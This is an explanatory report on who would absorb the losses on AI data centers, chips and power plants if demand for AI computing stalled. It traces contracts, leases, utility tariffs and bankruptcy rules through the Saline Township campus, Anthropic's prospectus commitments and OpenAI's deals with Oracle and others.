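# Who would pay for unused AI infrastructure if scaling stalled, and how that affects AI companies' decisions

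## What is being built, who owns it and what counts as a stall

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds many thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that cools and powers them. The chips train AI models by adjusting them against very large amounts of data, then run the finished models to answer users, which is called inference. Both training and inference take so much electricity that the industry measures the size of a site by its power. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much as a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), an overview by a research group that tracks AI computing.

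Companies commit to these sites years before the first chip arrives because they expect demand for computing to keep growing. If demand grew less than expected, the chips, buildings and power equipment would remain, along with the debts that financed them. Contracts, leases, electricity tariffs and utility law determine who would lose money.

### From the model to the power line

A campus under construction in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, includes every link in the usual chain. Its computing is for OpenAI, an AI lab, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centers and buy their computing from cloud companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). Related Digital (2025), the campus's developer, described it as part of a plan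 by OpenAI and Oracle to add 4.5 gigawatts of capacity.

The cloud company at the Saline Township site is Oracle. Like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it is a hyperscaler, a very large firm that runs data centers and rents out computing. At other sites the cloud company is a neocloud, a newer, smaller company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips and often borrows to buy them. According to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025), a post by a senior Oracle executive, Oracle will be a tenant in Saline Township and will fit out the halls with hardware for OpenAI.

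Related Digital is the landlord of the $16 billion campus. In its financing announcement, the company named the investment firm Blackstone as a fellow investor and funds managed by the bond firm PIMCO as the anchor lenders (Related Digital, 2026). PIMCO lends its clients' money, so the chain of funding extends to those clients.

DTE Electric, the local utility, will supply 1,383 megawatts. Its contract is with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, and runs for at least 19 years, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Michigan Regulators Approve State's First Hyperscale Data Center* (2025) reported that the site would raise DTE's electric load by 25%. The last link in the chain is DTE's other customers, whose bills cover the utility's approved costs.

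Users pay OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays rent to the landlord and a power bill to DTE, and the landlord pays its lenders. When a payment near the top of this chain fails, the shortfall passes down until it reaches a party that must pay regardless, or one that has already spent money it cannot recover.

The courts are already being asked to consider who would cover a shortfall at the Saline Township data center. The commission approved the power contracts on condition that DTE bears any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures. DTE calculated a net benefit of about $300 million for its other customers because the data center will share the grid's fixed costs, but that benefit lasts only as long as someone pays the data center's bill. Environmental and ratepayer advocates warned of stranded costs, meaning money spent on equipment that its expected user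 will no longer pay back, as Planet Detroit (2025) reported. In April 2026 Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, appealed against the approval. In her filing, she questions whether the collateral would be enough if the data center missed its contracted demand, left early or went bankrupt, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*. The collateral terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

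### The size of the buildout

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. In late October 2026, five companies' plans for the year added up to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI, accounted for the remaining $88 billion.

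Annual spending figures leave out what these companies have committed to pay in later years. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than $3 trillion of these commitments by the end of October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year before. Meta's is more than $800 billion, close to half of it for data center leases that have not yet begun, some with payments spread over 30 years.

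The total is rough because it includes some consumer hardware and content licences but omits existing leases and debt. Adding the labs' own commitments to buy computing, including Anthropic's, would count some money twice, because cloud companies often plan to pay their landlords with what the labs pay them.

Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more, each under a different company, were due to come online during 2026. Power developers have followed. Rives and Dlin (2026), drawing on S&P Global data, report that US companies had 156.9 gigawatts of new fossil-fuelled plants in planning or early construction in mid-2026, about 98% of it gas. Much of that may never be built, since developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of proposed plants from the queues for grid connection in 2025 alone.

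### Three classes of asset

A gigawatt of AI computing needs three sorts of equipment, which cost very different amounts and last for very different times.

| Asset | Rough cost per gigawatt | Useful life | Provider in Saline Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $30 billion | 4 to 6 years | Oracle |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical gear | $14 billion | 15 to 20 years | Related Digital and its investors |
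| Power plants and lines | $2–3 billion for a gas plant, plus lines | 30 years or more | DTE Electric |

The figures for servers and buildings come from Epoch AI and are per gigawatt of *server* power. Cooling and other overheads also draw electricity, so a gigawatt of total site power costs less, nearer $30 billion for everything. Confusion between these two measures may explain part of the spread in published estimates, but not all of it. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein with $50–60 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. Related Digital's $16 billion for a campus of just over a gigawatt is close to Epoch AI's figure for everything except servers, which suggests that the $16 billion excludes Oracle's hardware and that the hardware will cost more than the campus itself.

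The life of a chip is the least certain number in the table, and it matters most. A standard way to convert a purchase price into a yearly cost is to multiply it by a capital recovery factor, r(1+r)ⁿ / ((1+r)ⁿ − 1), where n is the asset's life in years and r is the yearly return investors require. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar spent on servers must bring in 24 cents a year. In this model, the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

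Chip owners tend to argue that chips have long useful lives. In a sponsored article in The Information, an executive at CoreWeave pointed to older Nvidia chips that still earn strong returns well past their expected lifespan. CoreWeave has an interest in that view, and the evidence comes from years when computing was scarce. A chip's useful life ends when nobody will pay more than its running costs to rent it, so a stall could shorten the useful lives of chips that still work perfectly.

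New data centers don't always require new power plants. DTE plans to serve the one in Saline Township from existing plants, with Green Chile Ventures paying for new battery storage. But ENR reported that the utility is also discussing as much as 6 to 7 more gigawatts with hyperscalers. Some of that demand would come from data centers built next to their power supply, and DTE's officials expect to need new gas plants for those.

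### When the contract is shorter than the asset

Suppose a utility builds a gas plant for $2.5 billion, expects it to run for 35 years, and has a 15-year contract to supply a data center. If the data center pays an even share of the cost each year, it will have paid 15/35 of the total when the contract ends, leaving about $1.4 billion unpaid. In general, the unpaid amount is C × (1 − T/L), where C is the cost, T the length of the contract and L the life of the asset. Level payments over the 35 years, as on a mortgage, leave more unpaid because the early ones go mostly to interest. At a 7% interest rate, about $2 billion would remain.

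An asset's remaining cost becomes a loss only if no new customer wants the asset, and in ordinary times there usually is one. But a stall would hit many sites at once, so the most likely replacement customers would be cutting back in the same year.

The parties can deal with the remainder in advance by raising the price so that the contract pays off the whole asset, adding a fee for leaving early, or signing for longer. Ford's payments under a 35-year contract with DTE cover the cost of a renewable energy project over the contract's life (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2024). Green Chile Ventures has a 19-year contract with an option to extend it by 20 years. The customer holds that option and will presumably use it only if computing is in demand, which is when the utility least needs the longer contract.

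Oracle's 19-year power contract outlasts about three generations of servers, so Oracle will have to refit the campus several times to make full use of the electricity. Even if it doesn't, it owes a minimum payment of 80% of contracted demand. Meta's 30-year leases create the same problem over a longer period. A company may therefore be able to stop buying chips within a few years but still owe rent and power charges for a decade or two.

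### Three kinds of stall

In this report, a stall is a lasting shortfall in the use of AI computing compared with the level companies built for. Use can still grow during a stall. For example, if capacity is fully used and then doubles while use rises by half, a quarter of the capacity is idle. The cause of a stall determines which chips go unused and which contract clauses apply.

In a *plateau*, larger training runs stop producing models that are worth the extra money, but people keep using the existing models. Owners can switch many training chips to inference, so their loss depends on how much of the spare capacity users absorb. If users absorbed all of it, there would be no stall in the financial sense. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps and check the results before going further, because returns to scaling are so uncertain. It also estimates that each tenfold increase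 in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. A company that wants to keep pace may therefore have to start its next site before it knows what the last one was worth, which weakens the protection that expanding in steps offers.

A *demand shortfall* is a drop in use or prices below what the builders planned on. Customers may decide the services aren't worth paying for. If a rival undercuts everyone, revenue can fall even as use climbs. Cheaper methods may also do the same work with fewer chips, though lower prices may attract enough new use to fill the chips again. Estimates of future demand vary widely. Rives and Dlin cite a June 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which estimates of data centers' electricity needs in 2030 differ by as much as 322 terawatt-hours. For scale, data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours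 in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*.

A *halt* means that training stops by law or by agreement among the labs. Existing models may stay in service, so the effect on chips resembles that of a plateau, but a halt can begin and end suddenly, and it raises the legal question of whether a government order excuses a buyer from paying. Prior (2026) reported in *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears* that chip shares fell on September 14, 2026 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down. New York's one-year stop on building large data centers, imposed in July 2026, is not a halt in this sense because it blocks new sites but not training. If anything, it makes existing capacity scarcer.

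### Demand and doubt in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply, and that market analysts could not yet connect the spending to appreciable returns. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centers in a single quarter, which Wang and Chen count among the real fundamentals of the boom. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of that revenue is cloud companies' spending on chips for the buildout, and it is little guide to what users will pay for the results. Wang and Chen conclude that the technology and much of the revenue are real, but that pricing is bubble-like in particular areas, including speculative data center projects.

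Doubts about the buildout have centred on cash. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of concern about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. In July the credit-rating agency Moody's had already warned that spending plans could threaten credit quality at six companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. The spending means that more of the buildout now depends on borrowed money, so a stall would affect lenders sooner, though demand is not necessarily weak.

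The computing contract sets what the lab owes for capacity it does not use, and guarantors pay if the lab cannot. The electricity tariff sets what the data center owes for power it does not draw. Any costs the tariff leaves uncovered fall first on the utility, and utility law determines how much of that it can add to other customers' bills. Some costs spread further, to a whole region's power users, to taxpayers and to savers. With these obligations established, the losses for a single site can be totaled under each kind of stall and compared with past episodes of overbuilding, and one can ask what an AI lab would gain by carrying on. A lab that would bear most of the loss itself has more reason to slow down than one risking other people's money.

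## Read the compute contract: what a lab owes for capacity it does not use

OpenAI's payments to Oracle are near the top of the Saline Township chain, but the contract that governs them is private. Anthropic's contracts are easier to read because the company had to file a prospectus, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed on October 26 and made its third revision, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 17, so a figure from the prospectus needs the date of its version.

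### How take-or-pay works

Large computing contracts are often take-or-pay, which means the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses what it bought. The supplier promises a quantity of working chips, with the building and power to run them, and the lab promises to spend at least a set amount over the term. If the lab's bill at the contract's prices is less than that amount, it pays the difference, known as a shortfall payment or true-up. In return for this commitment, the lab gets a lower price and a place in the queue for scarce chips, and the supplier gets income it can borrow against.

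The cost of a stall to the lab also depends on when the contract compares spending with the minimum. If it compares them every year, the lab owes money after a single year below the minimum. If it compares them only at the end of the term, the lab can make up for low use in one year by using more in a later one.

Payments usually start when the supplier hands over a block of working capacity, which can be years after the contract is signed. Before then, the supplier often has to meet conditions such as raising finance, securing a site and getting permits, and the deal may lapse if it can't. A lab that loses its customers before the handover owes nothing yet for that block, though the supplier may already have paid for the chips.

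After delivery, a lab needs a termination right to end the contract early. Some termination rights apply only when the other side breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem. Others let a party leave for any reason after giving notice, with or without a fee. A lab that has to stay may still be able to resell the capacity or transfer the contract to someone else, if the supplier allows it. Credit support, such as a deposit or another company's guarantee, changes who pays if the lab can't, but not what the lab owes.

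If a government halted training, a lab might also invoke a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event prevents it from performing. Many such clauses do not excuse payment, and a lab would struggle to argue that a training ban stopped it from using chips that could still run its existing models. The outcome would depend on each contract's wording, but a lab would be unwise to rely on the clause.

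### A formula for the loss

These clauses fit into a short subtraction:

Net cost to the lab = P − C − R

P is what the contract requires the lab to pay for capacity it does not use. C is the part of P the lab can cancel, minus any cancellation fee. R is what the lab recovers by reselling or reassigning the remaining capacity.

Suppose a lab has promised to spend $10 billion a year but needs only $6 billion of computing, so P is $4 billion. The table compares a contract with no exit to one that lets the lab drop the unused part on 90 days' notice, which it gives on the first day of the year. The resale price of 30 cents on the dollar is an assumption.

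| $ billion, one year | No exit | 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| P: payments for unused capacity | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C: payments the lab can cancel | 0 | 3.0 |
| R: resale at 30% of the contract price | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Net cost to the lab | 2.8 | 0.7 |

When the lab cancels the $3 billion, the supplier is left with the idle chips and loses whatever part of that money it cannot earn by renting them to someone else.

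R is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the stall. In a shortage it can exceed P, since a lab could rent out spare capacity for more than it pays. When many labs have spare capacity at once, the resale price falls, and at 10 cents on the dollar the first lab in the table would lose $3.6 billion. The calculated loss is therefore smallest during shortages, when labs are least likely to have unused capacity.

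### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total in its table of obligations blank, so readers added up the figures themselves. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, estimated cloud purchases at $475 billion or more and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated the total at roughly $800 billion.

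Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in AI commitments on November 2, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). On November 10 it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The October and November totals differ mostly because people counted different things, but some of the contracts also grew. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week.

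The total mixes firm promises with conditional ones. The parts below overlap, so they don't add up to $900.9 billion.

| Part | Amount | Amendment | If demand stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Nov 2 | Owed, with narrow exceptions |
| Agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions | $213.8 billion | Nov 2 | Some would fall away |
| Leases signed but not yet started | $451.2 billion | Nov 10 | Some can end before they start |
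| Due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion | Nov 10 | Almost all owed |
| Further payments that Anthropic only estimates | $150–175 billion | Nov 2 | Outside the total, not yet fixed |

The three cloud minimums are the firmest part of what Anthropic owes. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Spread evenly, that comes to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem. It can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft never delivers, but it can't leave because demand is low (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). In the formula, C is therefore close to zero for these contracts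 unless the supplier fails.

C is harder to pin down for the $213.8 billion. Subtracting that amount from the November 2 total leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%, but the two amounts don't correspond exactly to optional and firm spending. Many of the conditions concern the supplier, such as whether it can raise finance, find a site or get regulatory approval. Weak sales would not let Anthropic cancel such a deal. It can get out only if the supplier fails to meet its conditions, although a stall would make that more likely, because lenders would probably stop funding half-built sites. These terms also do little for Anthropic in the short run, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months, compared with $69.8 billion of total payments.

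Leases make up half of the November 10 total. Anthropic has begun to lease chips and data center space itself, as well as buying from cloud companies. A lab that does this takes on some of the risk that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Some of the leases depend on the landlord getting financing or permits, and Anthropic can terminate others.

Anthropic can pay part of its chip rent with notes instead of cash. Broadcom, a chip maker that leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of these notes, according to contracts filed with the prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes postpone the cost of unused chips, but also increase it because the interest is added to the debt. Broadcom shares the risk that Anthropic never pays. Anthropic blacked out the price of the chips in the filed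 contract, so an outsider can't compare the rent with what someone else would pay for the same chips.

### When the payments fall due

The scheduled amounts rise after the first year. The November 10 amendment puts $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, about $381 billion falls in the 39 months after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the 15 years to 2045, or about $30 billion a year on average. A stall would therefore be most dangerous from late 2027 to 2030, though new contracts could extend that period.

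Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. It spent $9.86 billion, 58% of that revenue, on computing and infrastructure. To keep the same ratio with $117 billion of payments a year, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times the current rate. Anthropic would reach that in under nine months if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, but would not reach it if growth stopped.

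At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could draw another $14.8 billion of credit, according to Sean, and the November share sale has added to that. This is about twice the payments due in the first year, so Anthropic could get through a brief slump. The same money would cover little more than a year of payments at the 2028 level, with nothing left for staff or other expenses.

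Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short. That rule would limit the damage if the company still follows it and its forecasts are sound. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, and Anthropic has signed or amended many of its largest contracts since then.

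### The SpaceX contract and the price of an exit

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has a much broader exit clause. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, which xAI built for its own models. In May 2026 it agreed to rent part of them to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). At full price, three years would cost about $45 billion, but because of the notice period, Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, or 8% of that total.

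Those terms are out of date, though people still quote them. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added an initial three months during which neither side could give notice. By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had rewritten the deal. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029. It would spend about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The deal consists of two agreements, whose initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

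Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in a newsletter article, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, and calculated that Anthropic could exit the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. If Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month from December until the end of May, it would pay $18.6 billion, about 15% of the maximum. Given those exit dates, a demand shortfall that began this month would cost Anthropic at most that much under the contract, and probably less.

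SpaceX would bear the rest of the loss. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk. When SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its Anthropic agreements as public exhibits, its lawyers replied that the rules did not require it because the business did not depend substantially on the agreements. They argued partly that SpaceX could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, since frontier computing was scarce. That was reasonable in 2026, when SpaceX was collecting roughly $3,850 a month for each of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, many of which it had bought to train its own models. But the argument depends on a shortage that a stall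 would end. If demand fell, Anthropic could use the exit clause, and SpaceX would have to find a new customer in the same weak market.

SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice, and it would have most reason to do so when chips were scarce and another buyer offered more. A lab with a short contract risks a shortage of compute rather than a surplus.

Suppliers charge more for computing capacity on short-term contracts. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and also to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

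Whether short-term capacity is worth its premium depends on how likely the lab is to need it. Suppose a long contract costs 1 per unit of computing whether or not the lab needs it, and short-term capacity costs 1 + m, paid only if the lab needs it. Let q be the chance that it doesn't. If the lab can't resell unused capacity, the short contract is cheaper on average when (1 − q)(1 + m) < 1, or q > m/(1 + m). At a 50% premium, a lab should choose the short contract only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that it won't need the capacity. A lab confident of its growth will sign the long contract, and so will one that expects someone else to absorb the loss on unused capacity.

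### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reported that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is about 15% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the 12 months from September, and a little over 1% of everything it has promised them.

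This mismatch has so far worked in Anthropic's favour. In the first half of 2025 the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because sales grew much faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. When sales fall, fixed costs take up a larger share of revenue. If a lab has revenue of $100 and a fixed computing bill of $58, a 20% fall in revenue cuts the money left for everything else by almost half, from $42 to $22.

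Anthropic's actual bill in the third quarter of 2026 was less rigid than this, because about half of it was for short-term computing that the company could let lapse. But over the next year, to September 2027, Anthropic must pay an average of $17.7 billion a quarter, more than its entire third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering businesses lower rates if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. If enough of them accept, part of the risk of a stall would pass to them, because they would be paying for AI they had stopped using. At $10.8 billion, this shift is still at a very early stage.

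### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has promised about as much as Anthropic, but far less is known about OpenAI's terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts as of mid-November, lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both figures are face values that include maximums as well as minimums. They also leave out most data center leases, which is one reason Anthropic's figure is lower than the $900.9 billion in its own filing.

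About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle, $250 billion is with Microsoft's Azure and, by subtraction, about $138 billion is with Amazon. OpenAI had published no prospectus, and its announcements and its suppliers' filings don't disclose whether it can cancel any of the $688 billion with these three companies. The remaining $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras, is partly cancelable.

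The lack of stated cancellation terms for OpenAI's contracts does not show whether OpenAI is free to leave or locked in. The tally lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Applying those proportions to OpenAI would be guesswork, because the two labs had different bargaining power and signed at different times.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle probably carries the largest yearly bill. It runs for five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*) and averages $60 billion a year, about 3.6 times what Anthropic owes Google. Payment depends on delivery. On November 23, 2026, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract, and that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete. If so, OpenAI can no longer expect the contract to lapse because Oracle failed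 to raise the money.

OpenAI's spending plans have changed more than its known contracts. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, and by July its investor presentation had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These forecasts are not binding. The largest known contract renegotiation came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and committed to the $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic's known contract revisions in 2026, with SpaceX and Google, also raised the sums involved.

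Nobody has yet seen how these companies renegotiate when demand is falling. A supplier with a valid contract could insist on full payment. But if that would bankrupt the lab, the supplier might prefer a smaller sum over a longer period, particularly if it also owns shares in the lab, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do in Anthropic. The two sides would then bargain down from the contract's minimum payment, and the lab may end up paying less than the formula predicts.

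### What a supplier's backlog proves

Cloud companies report these promises as backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum alone equals 19% of that. By AIStockWire's count, Amazon's contracts with the two labs total $248 billion, or about 43% of the backlog if all of it is included.

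A backlog is good evidence that customers have signed contracts and, for a contract like Amazon's with Anthropic, that the customer owes the money even if its needs change. It doesn't show that the customer will be able to pay, or that the supplier has built the capacity, and the supplier earns nothing until it delivers. Two labs account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's tally, so backlogs at Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon depend heavily on the same two companies and are not fully separate evidence of demand. If one of the labs stopped paying, several backlogs would shrink together.

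Suppliers also tend to report their largest deals only as part of a total backlog, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in July 2026. Its later post, *Adding it Up* (2026), compared filings for 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but only Akamai's filings name the deal. Anyone who wants to know what a lab owes therefore has to read its suppliers' filings as well as its own. However, adding up the amounts in both sets of filings would count some of the labs' payments twice, once as computing and once as rent.

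Maximums cause the most confusion in press coverage. Kahn's article said Anthropic had committed "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That sum adds the three October minimums to the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which is the maximum under a contract that Anthropic can exit in 2027. The October minimum was $269.4 billion plus whatever fell due to SpaceX before the first exit date. Such claims are also hard to check. An earlier report said Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years. The prospectus gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, and Zinner could not establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

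## Find who pays if the lab cannot: cloud companies, chip makers, landlords and lenders

Anthropic owes its three big cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computing, but they can collect only what Anthropic has. If a lab runs out of money, the loss moves to whoever paid for the chips and buildings. You can find that party by working out what the lab's creditors would recover, then following the unpaid amount through each site's financing.

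### The order of loss

The lab's shareholders lose first. While its shares are worth a lot, a lab can cover a shortfall by selling new ones, which dilutes existing shareholders but lets it keep paying suppliers. Once investors stop buying, the lab defaults. Lenders with collateral are repaid from it first, up to its value. Most suppliers and landlords hold little or no collateral, so they share what is left with the other unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims. Shareholders usually get nothing unless creditors are repaid in full.

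The supplier then bears whatever it fails to collect, and its investors absorb that loss in a similar order. Many sites belong to a special-purpose company, created to hold one asset and its debt, so that lenders can claim little beyond that asset. The company's owners lose first, then its junior lenders, then its senior lenders. A third party may also provide a backstop, which is a promise to pay or buy if the main customer does not. This guarantor's place in the order depends on what the promise covers. If it covers only senior debt, the junior lenders lose their money before the guarantor pays anything.

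For example, a special-purpose company buys $10 billion of chips to rent to a lab, using $1 billion from its owners, $2 billion of junior debt and $7 billion of senior debt. A chip maker promises to cover up to $3 billion of the senior lenders' losses. The lab stops paying rent and the chips sell for $4 billion. The owners lose $1 billion, the junior lenders lose $2 billion, and the chip maker pays the senior lenders the $3 billion they are still owed. If the chips sell for only $3 billion, the senior lenders also lose $1 billion.

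### What a bankrupt lab can do with its contracts

A US company can file for reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which stops creditors from collecting while it works out a plan. Section 365 of the code then lets it keep, transfer or reject each contract that still has time to run. To keep a contract, the company must make up missed payments and show that it can perform in future. It can usually transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids that. Rejecting a contract counts as a breach and leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for damages. A supplier usually cannot enforce a clause that lets it end a contract merely because its customer is bankrupt.

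A lab can therefore cancel a non-cancelable contract in bankruptcy, mostly at the expense of its shareholders and creditors. A lab reorganising during a stall would keep the contracts priced below market and reject the expensive ones.

Landlords do worse than other suppliers because Section 502(b)(6) of the code caps their claim for future rent. With level rent, the cap is:

Claim = annual rent × the greater of 1 and 0.15 × years remaining, up to a maximum of 3

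The landlord can also claim rent that was already overdue. The cap applies only to leases of real property, so it covers a building but not a chip lease or a cloud contract. The next table compares a landlord and a cloud company that were each due $1 billion a year for 20 more years. It assumes replacement customers pay 30% of the old price and unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, and it ignores interest.

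| $ billion | Landlord | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the lab promised | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Income from replacement customers | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claim against the lab | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Recovered on that claim | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Loss | 13.1 | 9.8 |

The cap generally doesn't protect a solvent guarantor, so landlords and their lenders have a strong reason to demand one. The cap matters more as labs such as Anthropic begin to rent buildings directly. But some data center agreements bundle space with power and cooling, so creditors could dispute whether those agreements are property leases.

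### Cloud companies

The simplest arrangement is a hyperscaler that builds with its own money. Amazon built and owns the Indiana campus where Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips. If Anthropic defaulted, Amazon would bear the whole loss, less whatever it earned by using the chips itself or renting them to others. Amazon's lenders have a claim on the whole company, so they would lose money only if Amazon itself got into trouble. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages about $11.6 billion a year until April 2036, roughly 5% of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026. Amazon could make up for that lost income by investing slightly less, though it may have built more for Anthropic than the minimum covers.

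Oracle is much more exposed because it rents many of its buildings and serves one dominant customer, OpenAI, on a five-year contract. In its report for the quarter ending November 30, 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract would cover only a quarter to a third of such a term. Oracle would therefore owe rent without matching income if OpenAI defaulted or didn't renew.

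Oracle has published no limit on that exposure. Its shareholders would lose first. Its bondholders and landlords would lose only if Oracle itself failed, because Oracle owes interest and rent whether or not OpenAI pays. They would then share what was left with Oracle's other unsecured creditors, and the cap would reduce the landlords' claims. Related Digital and the PIMCO-managed funds behind the Saline Township campus would also have to look for another tenant. Oracle has now secured its funding for the OpenAI contract, so investors have more money at stake if OpenAI can't pay.

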